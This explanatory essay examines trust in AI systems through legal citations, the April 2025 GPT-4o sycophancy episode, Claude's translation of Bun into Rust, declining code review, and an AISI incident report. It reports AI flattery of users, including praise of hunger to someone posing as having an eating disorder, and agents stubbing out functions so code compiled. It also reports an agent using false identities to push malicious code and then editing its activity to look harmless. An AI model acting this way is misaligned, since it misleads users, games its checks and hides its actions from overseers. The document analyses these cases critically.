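If lawyers have to check everything, AI may not save them much time. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that as AI speeds up lawyers' work, they have more to verify by hand, so the net benefit is often negligible. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply on a Canadian legal site, objects that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that even a draft of 60% quality saves meaningful time over starting from a blank page.

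A hypothetical example suggests that both can be right. Suppose a lawyer needs 10 hours to plan and write a brief, and another 10 to read the 40 cases it cites, at 15 minutes each. With an AI draft, she spends 7 hours editing. If she still reads every case, the brief takes 17 hours, which saves her 3. If she only confirms that each case exists, at a minute each, it takes less than 8 hours. Most of that apparent saving comes from skipping the reading, which she would have done if she had written the brief herself.

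The result changes if she is a specialist who already knows half of the cases she would have cited. Without AI, the brief would take her 15 hours. If the AI draft cites 40 cases that are new to her, using the draft and checking them all would take 2 hours longer than writing the brief herself. This may become more common, because Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones, than the GPT-3.5 models did.

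When a lawyer doesn't read the cases she cites, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to read them instead. In *Fletcher*, a lawyer filed a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements, and blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched several free legal websites for summaries that might have misled her and found none. They concluded that she had used AI for much or all of the brief, and fined her $2,500.

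## A chatbot update that flattered its users

A lawyer can look up a citation from a chatbot, but people who ask one whether a business plan is sound or who was right in a quarrel have no database to check. They mostly judge the reply by whether it seems reasonable to them. That check fails if the chatbot has learned to tell people what they want to hear, as ChatGPT did in April 2025.

### The update and its withdrawal

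OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that it flattered them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a more serious problem that Bloomberg had reported. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

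By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which it admitted that the new version had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

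### How training on approval produces flattery

After pretraining, OpenAI adjusts its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

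Small changes in the weight of each signal can determine which kind of reply training favours. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 1 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.3 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 45% of the total and approval for 55%, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.67 to 0.63. If correctness counts for 40% and approval for 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. Training will then favour flattery in similar conversations, even though nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

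Approval is still worth measuring, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people usually rate a reply soon after reading it, before they know whether the advice was good.

The pursuit of approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves. When a prompt contained both the user's belief and a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models sided with the source more often than with the user. If the pursuit of approval were the only cause, they would presumably have sided with the user more often. On this account, models too readily accept whatever appears in the conversation, which often includes the user's opinions.

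### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

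The trial with users was very unlikely to expose the problem, because a flattering model would do well on its measures, such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures favoured much the same behaviour as the new training signal.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, and let volunteers try some versions early. These are sensible changes. However, both accounts come from the company, and neither includes the test results or the weights of the reward signals.

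### Two differences from a calculator

A calculator shows 56 for 7 × 8 regardless of what its user hopes to see, but a sycophantic chatbot's reply depends partly on what the user seems to want. Two people could describe the same quarrel from opposite sides and each be told they were right. They would learn little from the replies and have no reason to complain.

The other difference is that a chatbot can change within days while keeping its name. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, and it did not announce this one because it expected the effect to be subtle. Someone who had tested ChatGPT carefully in March would have had good evidence about a model that the update then replaced. Polyp detectors and credit scores can also change in this way, but OpenAI released this update over two days to a product with 500 million weekly users.

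Central control also made the mistake easier to undo. Intel had to offer people new chips, whereas OpenAI could restore the old model for everyone in about a day. It acted quickly because the flattery was crude enough for users to notice and mock. A milder increase in flattery might have lasted much longer, because the people it affected would have liked the replies.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

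Researchers had mostly measured sycophancy as agreement with false statements. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined whether models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, with three sets of prompts.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than human advisers did. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. The third set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. This selection made the forum's own rate zero, but 51% is still a lot of approval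 for people whom most readers had condemned.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or critical. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was after sycophantic replies than after critical ones.

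| | People | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of the reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and those who got them were about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions.

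In the experiment with labels, which was not in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A notice saying that AI wrote a reply would therefore probably not protect anyone. Replies had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair.

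Nobody in the experiments got a neutral reply, so the results can't show how much of each difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues say that people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. In the live conversations, no outsider judged who had been right, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have had good reason. The ratings measured intentions after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether people later apologised.

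Newer models may be less sycophantic. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 average scores of 1.60 and 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Each average comes from about 4,000 test conversations. But Anthropic was grading its own products, and its definition of sycophancy covers unprompted excessive praise, agreement and apology. The scores don't measure how often the models would side with a Reddit user who had behaved badly, so they aren't comparable with the 51%.

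### What agreement is worth

People often check an answer against what they already believe. This worked for the students who noticed that a grandmother could not be as old as the altered calculator showed, because they knew roughly how old grandmothers are without using the calculator. A sycophantic reply always passes this check because it is based on the user's own opinion.

Probability theory shows how much is lost. Imagine a user who is 60% sure of something and asks an adviser who forms an independent view and is right 90% of the time. If the adviser agrees, the user should now be

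(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 93% sure.

An adviser who always agrees does so whether the user is right or wrong, so the calculation becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) and the user should still be 60% sure. If the user feels 93% sure, the conversation has done harm even though it contained no new falsehood.

Real chatbots fall between these extremes. Suppose a model sides with everyone who is in the right and with 51% of those who are in the wrong, the rate on the Reddit posts. If a user is 60% sure of being in the right, the model's agreement should raise that to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.51), or about 75%. This is probably too high, because it is generous to assume that the model sides with everyone who is in the right.

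Disagreement from a chatbot that usually agrees is much more informative than its agreement. If a chatbot agrees with 95% of people who are right and 70% of people who are wrong, a user who is 60% confident of being right should become 67% confident when it agrees and 20% confident when it disagrees. Users can make its agreement more informative by asking without revealing their own opinion, or by presenting a plan as somebody else's.

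### Chatbots that set out to persuade

A flattering chatbot leaves people's opinions where they were, or hardens them. Developers and campaigners can also instruct a model to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most participants discussed a British policy question in a text chat with either an AI or a human, without being told which. Before and after the chat, which typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100.

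The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second study after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

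| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

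In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered its participants a new bonus and could no longer detect any effect on donations.

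Listeners were poor at recognising false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. But the experiment did not show that falsehoods persuade better than truths, or that AI systems mislead more than people do. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not assign true and false claims at random, so they can't isolate the effect of false claims.

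The number of claims is a problem even when most are true. Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take more than an hour, about five times as long as the conversation. Listeners therefore have to take most of them on trust. Their feeling of having learned a lot doesn't show that the claims are accurate, because inaccurate claims produced that feeling as strongly as accurate ones.

### Reading an instrument or taking someone's word

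Philosophers disagree about what sort of trust this is. A person who reads a thermometer relies on a device, and the belief is justified if the device is reliable. Taking a friend's word means relying on someone who has considered the matter, may or may not be sincere, and can be blamed for misleading others. Sanford Goldberg defended this distinction in a 2012 article, arguing that a speaker's thinking can be careful or careless by the standards that apply to anyone who claims to know something, and that those standards do not apply to an instrument such as a clock.

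In 2020 Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller proposed a category in between, called quasi-testimony. A machine can produce sentences that function as testimony, but it has no moral standing and makes different kinds of mistakes from a person. They also thought machine assertions were scripted and confined to a narrow context, which described the voice assistants of the time better than it describes today's chatbots. Freiman has since argued that conversational AI shows that the standard theory of testimony is too centred on humans.

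The question matters because each kind of trust has its own safeguards. An instrument earns trust through testing, and the tests remain useful as long as the instrument stays the same and its reading doesn't depend on what the reader hopes to see. GPT-4o met neither condition in April 2025. A speaker earns trust partly by answering for what they say, but a chatbot cannot lose a friend or a job. Its maker can be held responsible, and OpenAI accepted that interpreting users' feedback correctly was its job. A fluent, sympathetic reply can encourage people to trust a chatbot as they would a friend, even though the reasons for trusting a friend don't apply. Treating a chatbot as an instrument still seems safer, provided that somebody repeats the tests for each new version.

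People's ideas about what a chatbot is may have little effect on how they use it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. Among the 470 people in the first experiment, those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental abilities, such as having intentions. But they reported less trust in the models' output than people who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 on a 7-point scale). Calling a chatbot a tool, as the calculator analogy does, doesn't necessarily make people more cautious.

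In the second experiment, 604 people answered the eight factual questions from Kim and colleagues' earlier study, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The four groups agreed with it between 74% and 77% of the time, with no significant difference between them. But people who had seen the machine video accepted fewer of the answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, 57% compared with 62% for all participants. The questions were low-stakes and the videos short, so a lasting belief that a chatbot is a friend could have a larger effect.

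### What a conversation can do that a calculator can't

Unlike a calculator, a chatbot that has the whole dosage problem can tell a nursing student that she has divided the wrong way round, then explain the method and answer her questions. This is an advantage over every earlier tool in this history, because most errors people make with calculators occur before they press a key.

A chatbot can also correct its user's beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and another study in which they increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. They also cite evidence that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on what the developer or user has told the model to do. In a more everyday example, Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot mentioned the other person's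 point of view more often than the sycophantic one did, and people who used the critical chatbot were more willing to make amends.

For this to work, a chatbot must sometimes keep its answer when a user objects and sometimes change it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the term regressive sycophancy for a model's switch from a right answer to a wrong one after an objection, and progressive sycophancy for a switch from wrong to right. If users object to 100 replies, 80 of them correct, a model that always gives in will spoil 80 answers and fix 20, while one that never does will keep all 20 mistakes. A test that only counts how often a model agrees doesn't separate good judgement from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore labels whether each of the user's claims is valid before grading the model for agreeing with it.

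## Software agents that do whole projects and act on their own

An AI agent consists of a language model, tools such as a web browser or a command line, and software that keeps the model working without a new request for each step. It can act on its own mistakes, while a chatbot's mistakes usually do no harm until its user acts on them.

### How an agent works

The user sets a goal, and the model writes a plan and a command for one of its tools. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes the next command, and this repeats until it reports that the job is finished or reaches a limit.

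Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to pay the month's invoices. The agent searches her email, reads the amounts, logs in to her bank and makes the payments. If it misses a decimal point and reads 1,250.00 as 125,000, it may send the money before she sees anything. A calculator responds only to the keys someone presses, and a wrong key can only put a wrong number on the display. An agent can handle all three of Voinea and colleagues' stages (input, transformation and output) and then act on the result.

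Long tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99^100). Real agents do better when a mistake produces an error message, because they read it and try again, but some mistakes, such as misreading an invoice, don't produce one.

For an agent, the formula for when a check is worth its cost needs another term, r, the share of the loss that can still be prevented when the check takes place:

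e × d × r × L > c.

In the earlier example with a 2% error rate, a check was worth 180 pounds. If the check comes after the agent has acted and only a quarter of the money can be recovered, it is worth 45 pounds. A late check can therefore fail the test because it recovers too little money, even though the agent is no more reliable than before.

### Translating Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs and tests JavaScript software, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to release memory explicitly. Bun often leaked memory because someone had forgotten to release it, or crashed because someone had released it twice. The language Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects many such mistakes.

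In May 2026 Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's model, to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it had an interest in the result. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he divided the work between himself and Claude.

He made the main decisions himself. He chose Rust, decided to translate everything at once, and asked for code that closely resembled the original so that his team could still maintain it. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

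Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated a file, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They found real bugs. In one case, the compiler had accepted new code that would have released a piece of memory while another component was still using it, then released it again.

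In Kim and colleagues' 2024 study, ChatGPT changed very few of its answers when asked to check them. Sumner's reviewers were more useful. They had a narrower task, used a newer model and couldn't see the original reasoning, and any of these differences might explain why. But they were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

Sumner also had to notice when the process went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, some copies began using commands that hid or discarded the others' unsaved work, so he had the instructions changed to forbid this. Later he asked for every part of the program to compile, and Claude replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins, which met the wording of the request but left the program incomplete.

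Some of Bun's tests could use up a computer's memory or disk space. Sumner wrote that isolating them required more than a polite request, so he used the operating system to limit their memory and processing power. The computer still crashed several times.

The finished change added just over a million lines. Reading it at 400 lines an hour would take one person about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies, but he relied on tests for much of the translation.

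### What the tests could and could not show

An automated test typically runs software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. On one Linux system, the suite made 1,386,826 checks. At first 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the translation into Bun's main code.

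He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he confirmed they were running. The check was sensible because an agent told to make every test pass could do so by removing the ones that fail.

The tests were strong evidence because they existed before the translation began, so the agents did not set the standard they had to meet. In a new project, an agent might misunderstand what its user wants and build the same mistake into both the program and the tests. The tests would then pass, much as a second Pentium with the same flaw would have repeated the first one's division errors.

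Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults that the old version did not have, and the suite appears to have missed all of them. Sumner says his team has fixed them. Three examples show how they got through:

- In Zig, a certain kind of internal check ran in every version of Bun. The Rust equivalent disappears from the version that users receive. One such check also added a file to a list, so that step disappeared too, and some projects stopped updating properly as developers edited them. The version used for debugging worked.
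- Claude left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from about 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit.
- Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, because the Rust code rejected the last byte and the Zig code had ignored it.

A million checks cover only a small sample of what users might do. The tests can miss a fault that appears only in very large projects, with unusual files or in a different version of the program. They also can't show whether the expected behaviour is desirable. The agents copied at least one old programming error from Zig, and the smaller storage limit then exposed it.

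Sumner's team has since added another check, fuzzing, in which software keeps feeding a program unusual inputs to find ones that break it. By July the fuzzing had run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing can find inputs that nobody thought to test, but it mainly detects crashes and similar failures, so a program that returns a wrong answer without crashing can pass.

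### How the new version has held up

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner says that it starts slightly faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed" the change. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that his installed copy of Claude Code contained the names of 563 Rust source files. The software company Prisma had found that the old version could stop answering database queries after a machine paused and resumed. A Prisma engineer told Sumner that the Rust version handled the same failures "perfectly".

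The first stable release of the Rust version came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. According to the release notes, *Bun 1.4* (2026), Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. Bun's developers attribute this to changes in how the program manages memory and schedules work, so the drop is little evidence about the translation itself. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed 202 issues in September, but this isn't a count of translation errors, because any large program has old bugs. The next day, *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) fixed some rare crashes and two new faults, at least one of which came from the previous release.

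The translation therefore looks successful so far, although most of the evidence comes from Bun's makers and their customers. Some faults take longer to appear. The Pentium bug went unnoticed by the public for more than a year, and the Dalmellington bug in Horizon lasted almost six years.

Sumner puts the cost of the AI work at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a manual rewrite estimated at nine months can take more than two years, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy. Even if Sumner's estimate is too high, the saving was probably large. But he had a working program to copy and a thorough set of tests, and few projects have both.

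### When the code outgrows its reviewers

At most companies, a colleague also reviews each change a developer proposes, called a pull request, before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

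Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Only part of this increase was due to AI. The researchers estimated a rise of about 46% by comparing developers' output before and after they adopted AI tools and adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. The pull requests also became larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. However, the researchers did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

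The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviews changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
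| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The amount of code that goes in without human review has grown more than the percentages suggest, because the number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, about 11 had no human review. There are now about 310 for each of those 100, and 32% of them, or about 99, have no human review. People commented on roughly 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the original 100, so the number they commented on grew more slowly than the total.

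A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, so such approvals don't prove deference. After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review. These AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. The fall in review seems to come more from the amount of code than from special trust in AI.

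The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit bug fixes soon after an AI-written change than to submit new features. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but these measures can miss serious incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. Reviews also teach colleagues how a program works, so a company that reviews less may have fewer people who can recognise a fault later.

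Public software projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Among these AI-assisted contributions, those from newcomers went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The opposite was true for work people did without AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an October study of 224 organisations with AI projects, found that AI-written pull requests were typically about eight percentage points less likely than others to have a human review. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Among contributors whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024,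 before coding agents were in use, compared with about 80% for contributors in general. Some of these people apparently worked with little review before they had agents.

### Actions that nobody requested

Bun's agents made mistakes inside a project that Sumner was watching. Agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, took actions that affected outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

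| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The agents also sent harmful files to real people and left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

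The actions took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data traffic and stopped all the runs within about an hour. By then, some of the agents' actions had already reached other people, because the monitoring was not designed to watch the agents as they worked.

The 8% rate of misbehavior (10 of 122) comes from a test of what the models could do at their most capable, so it shouldn't be taken as the rate for ordinary tasks. AISI gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and asked them to break into protected systems. Nobody specifically told them not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to complete within its intended scope, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions.

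The runs were not independent either, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort. The agents did not break out of the isolated test system, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports. AISI can't yet say how far the agents treated the outside world as part of a fictional exercise.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents of their own. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. A single case shows that an agent can do this, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Ordinary tasks are usually easier and the filters are normally on, so the rate is probably much lower than in AISI's test. But people give agents far more tasks in ordinary use than AISI did in its test, and they rarely read the full record of what the agents did. If one task in 100,000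 led to an unrequested action, ten million tasks would still produce about 100 such actions.

*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted. The empty functions in the Bun project fit that description too. They did little damage because Sumner noticed them and the tests would have failed, whereas AISI's agents could try a bad solution on strangers.

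### A new kind of risk, or wide scope and access

One reading of these events is that agency is a new kind of risk. A map with a missing bridge will send drivers the wrong way, but it won't find another way to misdirect them after someone closes the road. An agent that meets an obstacle can try a different route, including one that its user never thought to forbid. It can also interfere with the checks on its work, as the Mythos 5 agent did when it edited the evidence and pressured the reviewer.

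If this reading is right, unrequested actions should continue as models become more capable, even if their permissions stay the same. Agents would find harmful uses for access that had seemed safe. Models with the same access would also behave differently, because the danger would depend partly on how they choose their steps. AISI's results partly fit this reading. All seven models worked under broadly similar conditions, but one took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI also says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit this decision quickly enough.

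The other reading is that people delegate a wide range of work to agents and give them too much access, and that familiar safeguards can manage both. Every unsanctioned action in AISI's test depended on internet access that the agents didn't need, or could have had in a restricted form. A careful maintainer stopped the worst of these actions. Horizon had no agency, yet people's deference to it led to hundreds of wrongful convictions, so agency is not necessary for serious harm.

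If this reading is right, harm should fall sharply when developers restrict access, even if the model stays the same. Serious incidents should occur mostly where agents have broad permissions and their actions are hard to reverse. AISI already restricts network access in its other evaluations and is now auditing past ones for similar behaviour. Finding almost none would support the second reading, though other tests may also have given agents less reason to look outside. A better experiment would run the same model on the same task with open and restricted access, and record attempts as well as successes. If attempts stayed common under restricted access but no longer reached anyone, the restrictions would be controlling the harm without removing the tendency behind it.

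The two readings are compatible. The agents' access let them reach real people, and their choice of steps explains why AISI had not anticipated what they did. The second reading gives more useful advice for now, as long as people don't mistake a list of forbidden actions for a real limit on access.

### Permissions and steps that people can undo

Permissions limit how much damage an agent's error can do before anyone notices it. If the shopkeeper's bank lets her agent pay no more than 500 pounds in total without her approval, a misread invoice can't cost her 125,000 pounds. An agent that summarises records can have permission to read them but not to change them. These limits work best when the bank or operating system enforces them, because an agent may misread or ignore a written instruction.

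A limit also has to allow useful actions while blocking harmful ones. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but this also let them contact people. Restricting access to an approved list of download sites would have let them get the tools with much less risk.

Reversible steps help because they raise r, the share of the loss that a late check can prevent. Bun's agents worked on a separate branch, a copy of the code that Sumner could have discarded. After the merge, his team still had the old Zig code and could offer the new version to volunteers before the stable release. Users could go back to the earlier version if the new one failed. By contrast, no one can take back a message sent to a stranger or a file that has leaked.

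A person asked to approve every step an agent takes may stop reading the requests. If an agent takes 200 steps and each approval takes half a minute, its user spends an hour and forty minutes approving them. If only five steps are irreversible, the user could review just those for four minutes each and finish in twenty minutes. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study had similarly limited time, and much of their extra work was approving without comment.

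Some jobs leave little room for either safeguard. An agent that answers customers' email has to read messages from strangers and send replies that nobody can take back. Its owner can make it write drafts for approval, but reading them takes up part of the time the agent was supposed to save.

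## Whether deference to AI is following the earlier path

If an email agent's drafts are nearly always fine, its owner may start sending them unread. Once enough people do this without obvious trouble, it will seem as ordinary as paying the total shown on a till. AI use is spreading fast enough to make this plausible. However, people don't report trusting AI more as they use it more, and much of what made deference to earlier tools fairly safe is missing or incomplete for AI.

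### What made earlier tools ordinary

The earlier tools became ordinary partly because they became reliable enough for everyday use, schools and employers changed their examinations and tasks, laws gave people some way to contest errors, and the alternatives declined. Not all of this happened with every tool. Subpostmasters used Horizon because the Post Office gave them no alternative, even though the system had serious faults and they could hardly contest its figures. A lack of alternatives can therefore make deference routine even when it is unwarranted.

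AI has clearly become more reliable, but unevenly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy, by testing whether agents behave consistently, cope with changed conditions, predict when they are likely to be wrong and avoid serious harm. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. Larger models were usually better at estimating their chances of being right, but were often less consistent between runs.

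Examinations have been slower to change. Voinea and colleagues point out that calculators helped pupils most when teachers allowed them in tests as well as lessons. A chatbot can do more of the task than a calculator can, so it is harder to write a question on which it makes no difference. There is little good evidence on how far schools have redesigned their examinations, and Altman reportedly sees no systemic change.

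Responsibility for errors is clearest in the professions. Courts hold lawyers responsible for invented citations, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation similarly restrain doctors. But someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash has no professional between them and the answer, and no established procedure for disputing it, as there is for credit files. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes judgement shifting from people to AI systems without a matching shift in accountability.

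The alternatives to AI are mostly still available. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026. Roughly seven in ten of these non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year. However, 60% of all adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, so people can receive AI answers without opening a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people once had to buy a computer before they could use the internet, but new AI features reach them immediately, so not using AI has become something of an active choice.

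AI may change how people seek personal advice more than how they search for information. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) warns that people may consult friends and family less because a chatbot is always available and sounds more certain. If many people ask the same few systems, their decisions may also become more alike. These are still mostly predictions, but consulting friends less would matter because a friend's disagreement is one of the few checks on a chatbot's flattering answer.

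### Use, trust and checking

Surveys have to measure use, trust and checking separately, because people can use a tool they distrust and still check the answers of one they trust. The American figures below come from Gottfried and colleagues, who repeated each question in the same or nearly the same words. The figures for six countries come from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), and the figures on news come from its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

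| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
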